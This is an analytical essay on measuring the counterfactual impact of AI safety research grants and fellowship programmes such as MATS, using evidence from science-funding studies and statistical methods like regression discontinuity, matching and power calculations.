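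Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who left universities for industry with people in the same field, year and age group who moved between universities. Both groups chose to change jobs, so the comparison removes some of the selection involved in any move. Three years later, relative to the other movers, those who had gone into industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents. Patenting started from a low base. The chance of obtaining at least one patent in a given year rose by 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing a paper fell by 30 points.

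Luck can't explain much of this. Regression to the mean should also affect people who win a new university post, and it wouldn't increase anyone's patents. Akcigit and colleagues also found no sign that the two groups' output had been diverging before the move, as it might have if companies had hired people at a peak. However, they checked only the number of papers, and companies seem to select on citations.

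The drop in publishing also creates survivorship bias in research based only on publications. The citation results in the two earlier studies mostly describe movers who kept publishing.

A former independent researcher's record before the lab job probably overstates their usual output, and their public record afterwards may be incomplete. Both errors make employment look worse than it was when paper counts before and after are compared. The bias in citation counts is harder to predict, because the employer's name may increase citations. Alignment teams may also publish more freely than other industry researchers, as Anthropic did with its lengthy publications on sparse autoencoders, so the drop in papers could be smaller for people like Cunningham.

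### Is finding strong people useful in itself?

Supporters of grants can reasonably reply that even if grantees would have done just as well without the money, somebody had to find them. A funder that identifies strong researchers early may save employers months of searching. In that case, some of what looks like a mere selection effect from the researcher's side benefits the lab.

How much a funder's assessment helps a lab depends on what the lab already knows. Suppose a lab's assessment of candidates correlates at 0.5 with their ability, and the lab can also see the funder's equally accurate scores. If the lab and funder make unrelated mistakes, combining their assessments raises the correlation to about 0.63, a useful improvement. If both rely on the same references and few papers, the improvement could be close to zero. Kagan's account of personal networks makes the second case a real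 concern.

A completed grant is more informative than a score because it gives the lab a year of independent work to look at. A lab would find it hard to learn as much from an interview. But grants are an expensive way to screen people. At the typical stipend of about $100,000 a year, the 100 grants in the invented cohort would cost $10 million, or $500,000 for each of the 20 people hired. If the research would have happened anyway, all of that money pays for screening, and a short paid trial might give the lab much of the same information for less.

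AI companies could also afford to pay for this recruitment themselves. Akcigit and colleagues put the 2021 earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in US industry at $1.94 million. A charitable funder that recruits for these companies for free needs further reason to think its money does good, such as evidence that the people it finds would otherwise have gone into other work, or that the labs would otherwise have hired weaker candidates for the same safety jobs.

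If a funder defends a grant by saying it found someone who would have written the same papers anyway, the funder can't also cite those papers as proof that the grant affected research. The funder can still claim the months an employer saved, or the value of an earlier start.

Screening can also do harm, because employers who trust the funder's choices repeat its mistakes. The funder will reject some of the strongest applicants, and a lab that looks mainly at former grantees will miss them too. Chan had met several people who gave up on AI safety after two training programmes rejected them, so no employer will learn whether they would have been good at the work.

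## Comparing funded applicants with those narrowly rejected

Selection distorts a comparison of everyone a funder accepted with everyone it rejected much more than a comparison of applicants near the funding line. If a fund accepts scores of 2.5 and above, an applicant with 2.6 is probably not much better than one with 2.4, but only the first gets the money. Wang and colleagues studied NIH applicants using regression discontinuity, which relies on this similarity to estimate the effect of a grant.

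### How the method works

Suppose a fund with this cutoff wants to know whether its grants lead people into full-time AI safety work. In this invented example, an applicant without a grant has a 25% chance of doing such work eighteen months later, plus 10 percentage points for each point of their score. A grant raises any applicant's chance by another 10 percentage points.

| Score | Without a grant | With a grant | What the records show |
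|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Just below 2.5 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Just above 2.5 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 3.0 | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| 3.5 | 60% | 70% | 70% |

An outsider can see only the last column. If equal numbers of people scored 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5, the rejected applicants would average 42.5% and the funded ones 67.5%. Selection accounts for 15 points of that 25-point gap. The other 10 points are the effect of the grant, which appears at the cutoff as a jump from 50% to 60%.

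To find the jump in real records, a researcher would:

1. Collect the score of every applicant, including the rejected ones, and the same outcome for each of them.
2. Keep only the people within a chosen distance of the cutoff.
3. Fit one line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to the outcomes above it.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them.

The estimate is valid if Y(neither), what people would have done without the grant, doesn't jump at the cutoff. The two groups can differ, and scores can even predict success, as they do here, provided the chance of success rises gradually with the score. The selection effect then shrinks to zero as the groups get closer to the cutoff. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking that things fixed before the decision, such as earlier papers, don't jump there.

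Reviewers seem to find it hard to rank applicants near the funding line. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study of 620 funded grants, 59% of which would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of NIH grants in which scores picked out the top 2% but barely distinguished among the rest of the top 20%. The NIH usually draws its line somewhere in that range.

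Rejected applicants still differ from one another. Haining Wang also studied 10,625 papers rejected by the machine learning conference ICLR. Those with the highest average scores later received more citations than rejected papers drawn at random. Applicants far below the funding cutoff are therefore a poor comparison group, even if those just below it are a good one.

### What can go wrong at the cutoff

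The method is unreliable if the scorers know where the threshold is and care about the result. This could affect the Long-Term Future Fund's records, because its managers mainly wanted to know which side of the threshold an application belonged on. A manager who liked an applicant scored at 2.4 could easily have settled on 2.6, just above the threshold. Near winners would then be the people with a supporter at the fund, who might also help them later. An unusually large number of scores just above the threshold would be a warning sign.

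Because the fund raised its threshold twice, a study would have to measure each applicant's distance from the threshold at the time. Comparing people who scored 2.3 shortly before the first rise with people who scored 2.3 shortly after it would not isolate the effect of a grant. The collapse of FTX, which prompted that rise, also took away other sources of money, so the later group would have had a lower Y(neither) as well as no grant.

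Funders also override their own scores. *Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a conference abstract about the project that became the study by Traag and colleagues, notes that most of the programmes they examined had no hard cutoff. They used a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which allows for some people above the line missing out and some below it getting funded:

grant effect = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share of people funded

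Suppose that moving from just below the funding cutoff to just above it raises the share of applicants funded from 20% to 80%, and the share working in AI safety by 6 percentage points. The estimated effect of funding is then 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 percentage points. This estimate applies only to applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they were on.

### Later grants and jobs, but few extra papers

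The Dutch research council's Veni grants, which give €250,000 to recent PhD graduates, suit the method well because every winner has a higher score than every loser in the same competition. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Near misses | Near winners |
|---|---|---|
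| Applied for a midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won a Veni grant received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed one, a difference of about €180,000 without counting the Veni itself. Applicants at other neighbouring ranks didn't differ significantly in later funding, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

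Part of the gap arose because near misses applied less often for midcareer grants. Those who did apply won 25% of the time, compared with 44% for near winners. If near misses had applied as often as near winners and still won 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a midcareer grant, which would have closed 5 of the 16 points between the groups. If we use the near winners' success rate instead, applying less often accounts for about 8 points.

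Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff, so the narrow winners don't seem to have won later grants by producing more or better-cited research. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers or given the winners time to write better proposals. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary from the research institute behind the study by Traag and colleagues, earlier winners also had an advantage in that study's much larger set of programmes.

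A second Dutch scheme, which pays for early-career researchers to work abroad, gave a similar result for research output. Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, found that the grant had no significant effect on publications, citations or the chance of leaving academia.

That last result may be compatible with the higher dropout rate that Wang and colleagues found among near misses, because they counted anyone who stopped applying to the NIH as a dropout. The near misses in the Veni competition also applied less, and Bol and colleagues found that this wasn't because they had left academia or moved abroad. Some of those who stopped applying to the NIH may likewise have continued as scientists with other funding.

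### Studies without a clean cutoff

When a funder's scores are incomplete or its decisions don't follow them, researchers can instead match funded applicants with similar rejected ones. Matching is easier but requires the stronger assumption that the data include every difference between applicants that affected both the funding decision and their later careers.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied people who applied to three early-career schemes at the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016 and reached the final stage. Of these, 408 were funded and 406 were rejected. The researchers had incomplete scores for the applicants, and they gave some of the rejected applicants more weight in the analysis so that the rejected group resembled the funded group in age, earlier funding, publications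 and other characteristics.

The winners went on to receive more research income, but winning had no significant overall effect on publications or citations. Any remaining differences in ability would most likely have favoured the winners, so selection could explain some of the extra income but probably not the lack of an effect on publications or citations. Stavropoulou and Viney also left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere. This makes it easier to compare having an award with having none, but removes some of the strongest people from the comparison group.

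Women who won the award were cited more than women who lost, while men showed no such gain. Of the 24 women interviewed for a related study, 14 had taken maternity leave during their award, and women praised its protected time and maternity policies. These benefits could plausibly explain the difference between the sexes, but that difference is less certain than the gain among women. Based on the published standard errors, a difference this large in the effect on yearly citations would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

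The disagreement about methods is sharpest over the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships. An earlier regression discontinuity study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found that a fellowship raised publications by 20% over five years. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that the method isn't valid here, because about one decision in eight went against the order of the scores. NIH staff considered their institute's priorities and the quality of the training offered, as well as the scores.

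Heggeness and colleagues instead matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants, using records from 1996 to 2008. In their main sample, 26.6% of fellows later won an NIH research grant, compared with 16.5% of unsuccessful applicants. Matching reduced this gap from about 10 percentage points to between 4.0 and 6.3, so selection may account for roughly half of it. For R01 and equivalent grants, which mark a scientist as independent, the estimated effect was 2.6 to 4.6 points.

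Even these figures may be too high. One version of the analysis first restricted the data to comparable people at the same institute in the same year, then matched them on score alone. Its estimates fell to 1.5 and 1.0 points and could have been due to chance. Heggeness and colleagues argue that their data leave out little that affected the decisions, but the staff read whole applications and clearly acted on what they found. However, *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) found that review scores predicted later success better than staff discretion did. So the people chosen out of order may not have been stronger, in which case the staff's choices would have biased the comparison less.

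### Productive scientists who were already speeding up

Some studies compare winners with all the losers, then subtract what each group was producing before the decision. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) did this for 190 young Russian medical researchers, 46 of whom had won grants worth about $10,000 or $20,000 over two years. In the larger of the two competitions, the median winner published 5.5 articles in the next five years and the median loser 6. Citations didn't differ significantly either, but that competition had only 24 winners, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

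Saygitov then pooled his results with six studies from other countries. Winners had gained 1.23 more papers than losers over four or five years, but he attributed this to what he called maturation rather than to the grants. Scientists who had already published a lot tended to increase their output faster, whether or not they won, and funders had chosen more of them.

The pooled averages partly support Saygitov. Winners went from 15.0 papers to 17.6, and losers from 11.3 to 12.9. If the winners' output had grown at the losers' rate of 14%, they would have added 2.1 papers instead of 2.6, so their higher starting level explains about half of their extra gain. Saygitov thought maturation was also faster at higher levels of output, which could explain the rest. But his evidence was a pattern across studies, so a small real effect remains possible.

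The same problem would affect a before-and-after comparison of alignment researchers. Someone whose output is already rising is a natural choice for a grant, and their output would probably have kept rising without one. Subtracting their output from the year before the grant doesn't remove this advantage.

### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

Alignment funders and fellowship programmes could run similar studies, but they have published almost none. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes that bring people into the field, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact. None had published data on a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

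The programmes with the most money seemed to share the fewest details. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term. AI Safety Camp, with a budget of at most $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had published a full external assessment. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had probably commissioned it because fundraising was going badly. He added that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail several times but had not published the results. The audit therefore measures what outsiders can check, and funders may know more.

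Thomas-Walters proposed a study that programmes could do with records they already have:

1. Take the application scores from past rounds.
2. Find out from public sources such as LinkedIn who was working full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, and who had published research.
3. Compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, combining several programmes because each cohort is small.

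Nobody would have to fill in a survey. Programmes would need either past applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data this way, and she suggested asking future applicants for permission on the application form. She also recommended announcing the definitions and the analysis in advance, and having the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know which applicants got in. LinkedIn would still miss some people, as it did in Clay's study of former fellows, but researchers would start with a complete list of names.

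MATS would be hard to include. Kidd explained that its mentors, not its staff, choose the fellows, so there may be as many cutoffs as mentors. A study would need each mentor's ranking and a way to handle applicants whom one mentor rejected and another accepted.

### Would a lottery be better?

One commenter suggested that MATS go further and choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers and that the best of them want to work only with the strongest people. He also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and thinks "every MATS cohort counts". The most important results, such as new organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme.

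Thomas-Walters replied that urgency was a reason to use past records, because studying them wouldn't change who gets in. That answers Kidd's objection to a lottery, but unlike a lottery, records can't guarantee that people on either side of the cutoff were alike.

A narrower lottery would avoid most of the downside. Mentors could accept their clear favourites as usual and draw lots only among candidates they couldn't choose between. Another commenter argued that this would be fair if the programme explained it beforehand, and suggested giving the losers a certificate for reaching the final draw. Science funders already do something similar. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a ballot for one scheme after reviewers have screened the proposals. Applicants favoured the idea by about two to one, according to a survey that Haining Wang cites.

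### Most of the value may lie far from the line

A cutoff study can't measure the effect on applicants who were certain to get in. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, said that its fifteenth-best candidate is about as good as the sixteenth, but that the programme exists mainly for the best three. Those three may have more impact than the other twelve participants combined, and no rejected applicant is comparable to them.

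Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter AI safety anyway, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff. She agreed that her design would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but is less suited to deciding whether the programme should exist.

Her reply is convincing if the outcome is having a job in AI safety, because someone with a 95% chance of getting one has little room to improve. It is less convincing if the outcome is the value of the research. A programme that raises the value of a top researcher's work from 100 to 110 adds more than one that raises someone else's from 5 to 10.

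Evidence from the European Research Council is consistent with this objection. Havari, Meroni and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, found no significant effect on productivity or quality at the cutoff. When they instead compared how winners' and losers' records changed over time, they found gains in several fields, apparently driven by the top-ranked applicants. The grants may have helped those applicants most. But Saygitov's maturation would produce the same pattern, since top-ranked scientists may already have been improving fastest, and the cutoff comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

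### How many people a study would need

Alignment programmes are small, so a study could easily miss a useful effect. Suppose that a share p of near misses and a share q of near winners are working in AI safety after eighteen months. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about

people per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

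For a rise from 50% to 60%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people in each group.

A regression discontinuity needs more applicants than a simple comparison of average outcomes, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score on each side of the funding cutoff. It needs four times as many if applicants are spread evenly over the range of scores and outcomes change linearly with the score.

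| True change | Simple comparison, people per group | Regression discontinuity, people per side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 | about 6,250 |
| 50% to 60% | about 385 | about 1,540 |
| 50% to 70% | about 90 | about 360 |

Kidd says a typical MATS cohort has more than 100 fellows. If a quarter of 100 fellows were near the cutoff, a simple comparison would need about 15 cohorts to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60%. Pooling applicants across programmes would be much faster. Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. A quarter of them would be enough for the simple comparison but not for the discontinuity analysis. Programmes also score people by different standards, so a pooled study would have to compare applicants within each programme and round.

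If a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants were near its funding threshold, a simple comparison could detect an effect of about 14 points, though many of the grants weren't for research.

A study that is too small may wrongly persuade people that a programme doesn't work. If 60 of 100 funded applicants and 50 of 100 narrowly rejected applicants had AI safety jobs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −4 to +24 percentage points. That result wouldn't be statistically significant, but it would be consistent with a large benefit.

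### What a job offer can and can't measure

Even a study with thousands of people would estimate only Y(grant) − Y(neither), the effect of a grant compared with having neither a grant nor a lab job, for applicants near the funding cutoff. It couldn't show whether they would have done better as employees, because rejection by a funder doesn't give anyone a lab job. The estimate itself would be less reliable if some narrowly rejected applicants took a job they had already been offered or found another grant.

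Employment is also a doubtful measure of what a grant achieved. If near winners and near misses compete for the same jobs, a grant may only change who gets them. Suppose 100 near winners and 100 near misses compete for 100 AI safety jobs, and each group would fill 50 of them without grants. If grants help near winners take five jobs that would have gone to near misses, 55% of near winners and 45% of near misses will be employed. The study would show a 10-point effect, even though the same number of people would have AI safety jobs as without the grants.

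Employers can usually see who won a grant, too. The Veni winners did better in later competitions and were more likely to become professors, though their research did not measurably improve. A lab might similarly prefer a former grantee because another organisation had already chosen them. The grant would then appear to have produced a better researcher when it had mostly provided a credential.

If the study counts only lab jobs as success, it also assumes part of the answer to the question of credit. A grantee who does excellent research and stays independent would count as a failure, and one who produces nothing on the grant and then joins Anthropic would count as a success. To find out what the grants did for research, evaluators would have to assess the work itself.

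## What the same people would have produced as employees

Nobody has run a study that could show whether grantees would have done better as employees. But the employment counterfactual breaks down into smaller questions, and there is evidence on some of them:

1. Was a job on offer at the time?
2. Would the employer have let the person work on the same project?
3. Would mentors, colleagues and computing power have improved the work?
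4. Would anyone outside the company have seen the results?
5. Who would have filled the post otherwise?

### Was a job on offer?

What someone would have produced in a lab job, Y(job), matters only if a lab would have hired them. Someone who turns down a grant to look for a lab job can expect to produce

chance of an offer × Y(job) + (1 − chance of an offer) × Y(neither)

In the invented example used earlier, Y(grant) is 10, Y(job) is 13 and Y(neither) is 4. With a 30% chance of an offer, looking for a job has an expected value of 6.7, well below the 10 from the grant. Looking for a job is the better choice only if the chance of an offer is above two-thirds. A sceptic who compares 13 with 10 is assuming that the offer was certain.

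Labs often turn down people who later do well. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan recalls that the organiser of a 2015 workshop said Chan probably wasn't good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI rejected Chan for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. By early 2023 Chan had received offers from AI labs and had worked on at least five papers in a year.

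Beth Barnes added her own history to the post. She did not get an interview for an internship at a big technology company. Later she had a fixed-term role at an AI lab and hoped to stay, but the lab ended the role and offered her a very junior job as an operations assistant. There was also talk of firing her at an AI lab because people weren't excited about her work. She went on to run the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. Chan and Barnes also both knew of a strong candidate who was rejected because of a clerical error and later got the job.

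A lab's decision to hire someone in 2025 is weak evidence that it would have hired the same person in 2023. Barnes's history also shows that what a researcher would have produced as an employee depends on the job, since her work went badly with one employer and well with another.

However, both are success stories. Chan wrote the post to encourage people who had been rejected. Someone who gave up after two rejections, or who really was unsuited to research, would have had little reason to contribute. The two histories show that a strong researcher can lack a job offer, but not how often this happens. They are also weak evidence about grants, because Chan and Barnes developed mostly through study and employment.

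MATS asked mentors in its Winter 2023–24 programme to assess 56 fellows, and they thought 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. This gives a rough idea of how common offers might be. The share among ordinary grant applicants was probably lower, because the programme had accepted 15% of its 429 applicants and the fellows had just spent months working with a mentor.

Pay differences also make it seem likely that most grantees had no lab offer. AI researchers who left universities for industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, according to Akcigit and colleagues. A grantee with a lab offer would often have had to give up a lot of money to stay independent, though some people do.

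### What people expected to do instead

At the start of the winter programme, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter if the programme hadn't existed.

| Alternative to the programme | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
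| Taking classes | 13% |

MATS's summary says fellows could give several answers, while its fuller account says they had to pick one. If they picked one, 37% expected to do alignment research even without the programme, so it could improve their research but was less likely to be the reason they did it. One fellow expected to do similar research with less mentorship.

The fellows in the 21% would otherwise have had jobs, but generally not the AI lab jobs that sceptics of independent research have in mind. Comparing them with lab employees would make the programme look worse than it was. One fellow did mention a job as a research engineer at an AI lab, but added that "this may not have been realistic".

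Another fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley, and would have gone back to PhD research if that hadn't existed either. What this person would have done instead depends on whether we imagine one programme disappearing or all of them. The first comparison is the relevant one for a donor choosing between two programmes, and the second is relevant to whether the field needs fellowships at all.

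### What alumni say the programme changed

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. When asked how much sooner the publication had appeared because of the programme, 10% said more than six months and 14% said one to six months.

The 78% is less impressive than it looks. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, and the 78% is presumably a share of that group, which works out to about 38 of the 72 respondents. If none of the alumni who didn't respond had such a publication, the share of all alumni would be about 24%. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which takes less work than most conference papers.

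MATS also doesn't report how many people chose "possibly" and how many chose "probably". If "possibly" means a 30% chance that the work would never have appeared without the programme, and "probably" means 70%, then between 11 and 27 of those 38 people's publications would exist because of the programme.

The answers also mix up acceleration (something happened sooner) with creation (it would never have happened otherwise). An alumnus who organised two conferences chose "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise" and also said that the programme sped things up. The two answers may refer to different conferences, but they can't both be true of the same one.

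Self-reports are most useful for facts that people know about themselves, such as whether they had a job offer or enough savings to keep going. The winter fellows' answers to MATS's question are fairly good evidence of this kind, because the fellows gave them before they knew how the programme would turn out. Alumni are less reliable about how good their work would have been without the programme, since they can't observe that any better than we can, and gratitude may lead them to overstate its effect. Still, none of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published data on a comparison group, so most of the available evidence is self-reports like these.

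Some MATS alumni reported harm. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. Such answers are easier to trust than praise, but MATS published only a selection of responses, so we can't tell how common they were.

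In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. For these people, the payment probably didn't determine whether they did the research. MATS had found a similar figure, 35%, in an earlier survey, but cautioned that alumni already knew how valuable the programme had been, and that anyone who found the stipend too low had never joined.

The figure is hard to apply to personal grants. MATS also provides housing, meals, an office and a mentor. With that support, someone might do the program for ten weeks without pay but be unwilling to work alone for a year on savings.

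### Would the employer have backed the project?

A lab might have hired the person but given them different work. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS. Organisations doing technical research mostly wanted what MATS calls iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. They expected to need more people with entirely new research ideas within about two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

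Labs also separate safety research from production work, which involves building safety measures into commercial models without making them worse at coding or following instructions. Labs usually give production roles to engineers they already employ, so a newcomer would more likely have joined a research team and worked on its existing agenda. Someone who wanted to extend that agenda might have lost little by joining, but someone with an unusual theory would probably have had to put it aside.

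OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. The company sees more of a role for outsiders in conceptual and theoretical work, including ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. It also notes that today's main methods may stop working as AI advances, in which case research that never depended on them would become more important.

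OpenAI had a reason to praise outside research, because the donation makes it look good. But a lab has little reason to exaggerate the limits of its own research, and this division of labour fits what Teichman heard about hiring. The evidence, however, supports outside research more clearly than it supports lone researchers, because the Alignment Project typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project and OpenAI's money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed.

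### When scientists can choose their own projects

The best evidence on whether freedom improves research comes from the life sciences. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives them great freedom to experiment, with scientists who relied on standard NIH grants. The two kinds of funding differ in several ways.

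| | Howard Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A person, who can change topics | A project with set aims |
| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| First review | Fairly lenient | As strict as later ones |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Two more years of reduced support | The money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Varies in quality |

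The researchers had no data on the institute's runners-up, so they had to build a comparison group. The Azoulay and colleagues working paper explains how:

1. They took 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, along with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields.
2. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age, gender and other characteristics.
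3. They removed 4 investigators and 45 prize winners who had no good match in the other group.
4. They gave each prize winner a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), where p was the estimated chance of an appointment. A prize winner with a 50% chance counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance.
5. They compared how much the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

Relative to the comparison group, investigators' output rose by 39% for all papers and by 97% for papers among the 1% most cited. A simple comparison, without the weighting or the adjustment for earlier output, would have given 52% and 162%, so selection would have inflated the effect considerably.

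Investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. This suggests they were taking more risks, because if the institute had only picked better scientists, we would expect more successes but not more failures. Their research topics also changed more than the prize winners' did.

The evidence has limits. The institute's judges may have noticed promise that didn't show up in publication records. Investigators had much larger budgets and didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They were also exceptional scientists, so the results may not apply to beginners. Azoulay and colleagues think the terms of the funding explain most of the difference, but they can't fully separate the effect of those terms from that of the extra money.

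All of these scientists also had jobs at universities or research institutes. The study therefore compares two ways of funding employees, and doesn't show that working independently is better than being employed. A typical alignment grant offers the freedom of a Howard Hughes appointment without its length or feedback. Logan Riggs, for example, could move from language-model tools to sparse autoencoders, but each of his grants lasted only six months. A lab that let its researchers choose their own topics for five years would be closer to the Howard Hughes model than most grants are.

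The two groups' output didn't begin to diverge until four or five years after the appointments. If risky alignment research takes as long to produce results, an evaluation after two years could miss most of the benefit.

### Mentors, colleagues and computing power

Working alone has drawbacks. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72% of alumni considered mentorship either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. One alumnus found being an independent researcher "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found living on short-term grants too stressful.

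A lab provides mentors, colleagues and computing power all year, and fellowship programmes now provide them for a few months. MATS offered fellows in its ten-week autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month for living expenses, $8,000 a month for computing, and mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. During the programme, a fellow's working conditions may be close to an employee's. Afterwards, a personal grant can pay for more computing but not for access to the internals of a lab's private models.

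How much working at a lab would have changed the research depends on the project. Cunningham and colleagues needed little computing power for their sparse autoencoders, so advice from a good mentor might have changed their paper more than extra computing power would have. But nobody outside Anthropic could have done the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

People in the field disagree about which setting produces better research. In an online discussion about donating to individuals, one participant described a common belief that most alignment researchers do worse work on their own than in a university group, non-profit or company. Another replied that labs had led many alignment researchers into work that mainly makes AI more capable, and that academics often end up chasing prestige. This second participant thought most of the best work came from independent researchers and very small organisations.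 They accepted that many independent researchers make no progress and that organisations get more reliable output from their staff, but thought much of that output did more harm than good.

Both participants could be right about productivity, because organisations may raise the output of a typical researcher even if the rare outstanding results come from people working alone or in small teams. Neither gave figures. The small organisations cited in the reply included Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which both employ people, so the reply is a better argument against large employers than for personal grants.

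The two also disagree about which work has value. If a researcher joins a lab's safety team and ends up making its models more capable, someone worried about the pace of AI might give the researcher's Y(job) a negative value, however productive the researcher is.

MATS has a little evidence on how often this happens. It identified three alumni of its early programmes who said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text. They were about 4% of the 74 people who had answered by then, far fewer than the reply's "many". But the most engaged alumni were probably the most likely to answer, and the critic might count some of what the others called alignment research as capabilities work.

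### Research that stays inside the company

A lab employee may do better work that fewer people can read. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who moved to industry published far fewer papers, and that about 70% were still in industry five years later. If a lab had hired an independent researcher two years earlier, the researcher's public output might have dropped two years earlier too. This is only a rough guide, because the publication results cover moves made between 2004 and 2018, before most of today's alignment teams existed.

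An unpublished safety measure in a widely used model may prevent more harm than a well-known paper, although other labs can't easily copy it. Suppose a researcher produces work worth 13 at a lab, of which the public can see only 5, and would have produced work worth 10 on a grant, all of it public. Employment was better by 3, but an outsider would conclude that independence was better by 5.

If we care mainly about knowledge that everyone can use, counting the private 8 in full would be the opposite error, and the grant may have been the better choice. Evaluators need to decide how much private work should count before they compare the two settings. Otherwise, they may choose whichever definition supports the answer they prefer.

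### A career that starts a year earlier

A hypothetical programmer wants to move into alignment research. Without a grant, she would spend two more years in her programming job and then join a lab. With a grant, she does a year of independent research and joins the lab a year sooner. Her research on the grant is worth 4 units, and each year at the lab is worth 10.

| Over ten years | Independent research | Lab research | Total |
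|---|---|---|---|
| With the grant | 4 | 9 years, worth 90 | 94 |
| Without the grant | 0 | 8 years, worth 80 | 80 |

The grant's effect is 14, from the year of independent research and one extra year at the lab. A funder that credited the grant with her whole career would claim 94.

That extra year could be worth more than 10 if she improves with experience. Suppose her work is worth 10 in her first year at the lab and 1 more each year after that. With the grant she reaches her ninth year, which is worth 18, so the effect rises to 22. If the total period is fixed, starting a career earlier adds a year of experienced work at the end.

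It also makes results available sooner. That matters a lot to people who, like Ryan Kidd, expect artificial general intelligence within a few years, because safety research that comes afterwards may be too late.

### An idea that no employer would have backed

Now imagine someone who already has a lab offer. The lab would put him on an existing project, where his work would be worth 13. He takes a grant instead to pursue an idea that no employer wants to fund. There is a 10% chance that the idea leads to something worth 200, and a 90% chance that the year is worth only 1. On average, the grant produces

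0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9

The grant is the better choice on average, even though nine out of ten people like him will do worse than they would have at the lab. An evaluator who looks at only a few such grants will probably see only failures.

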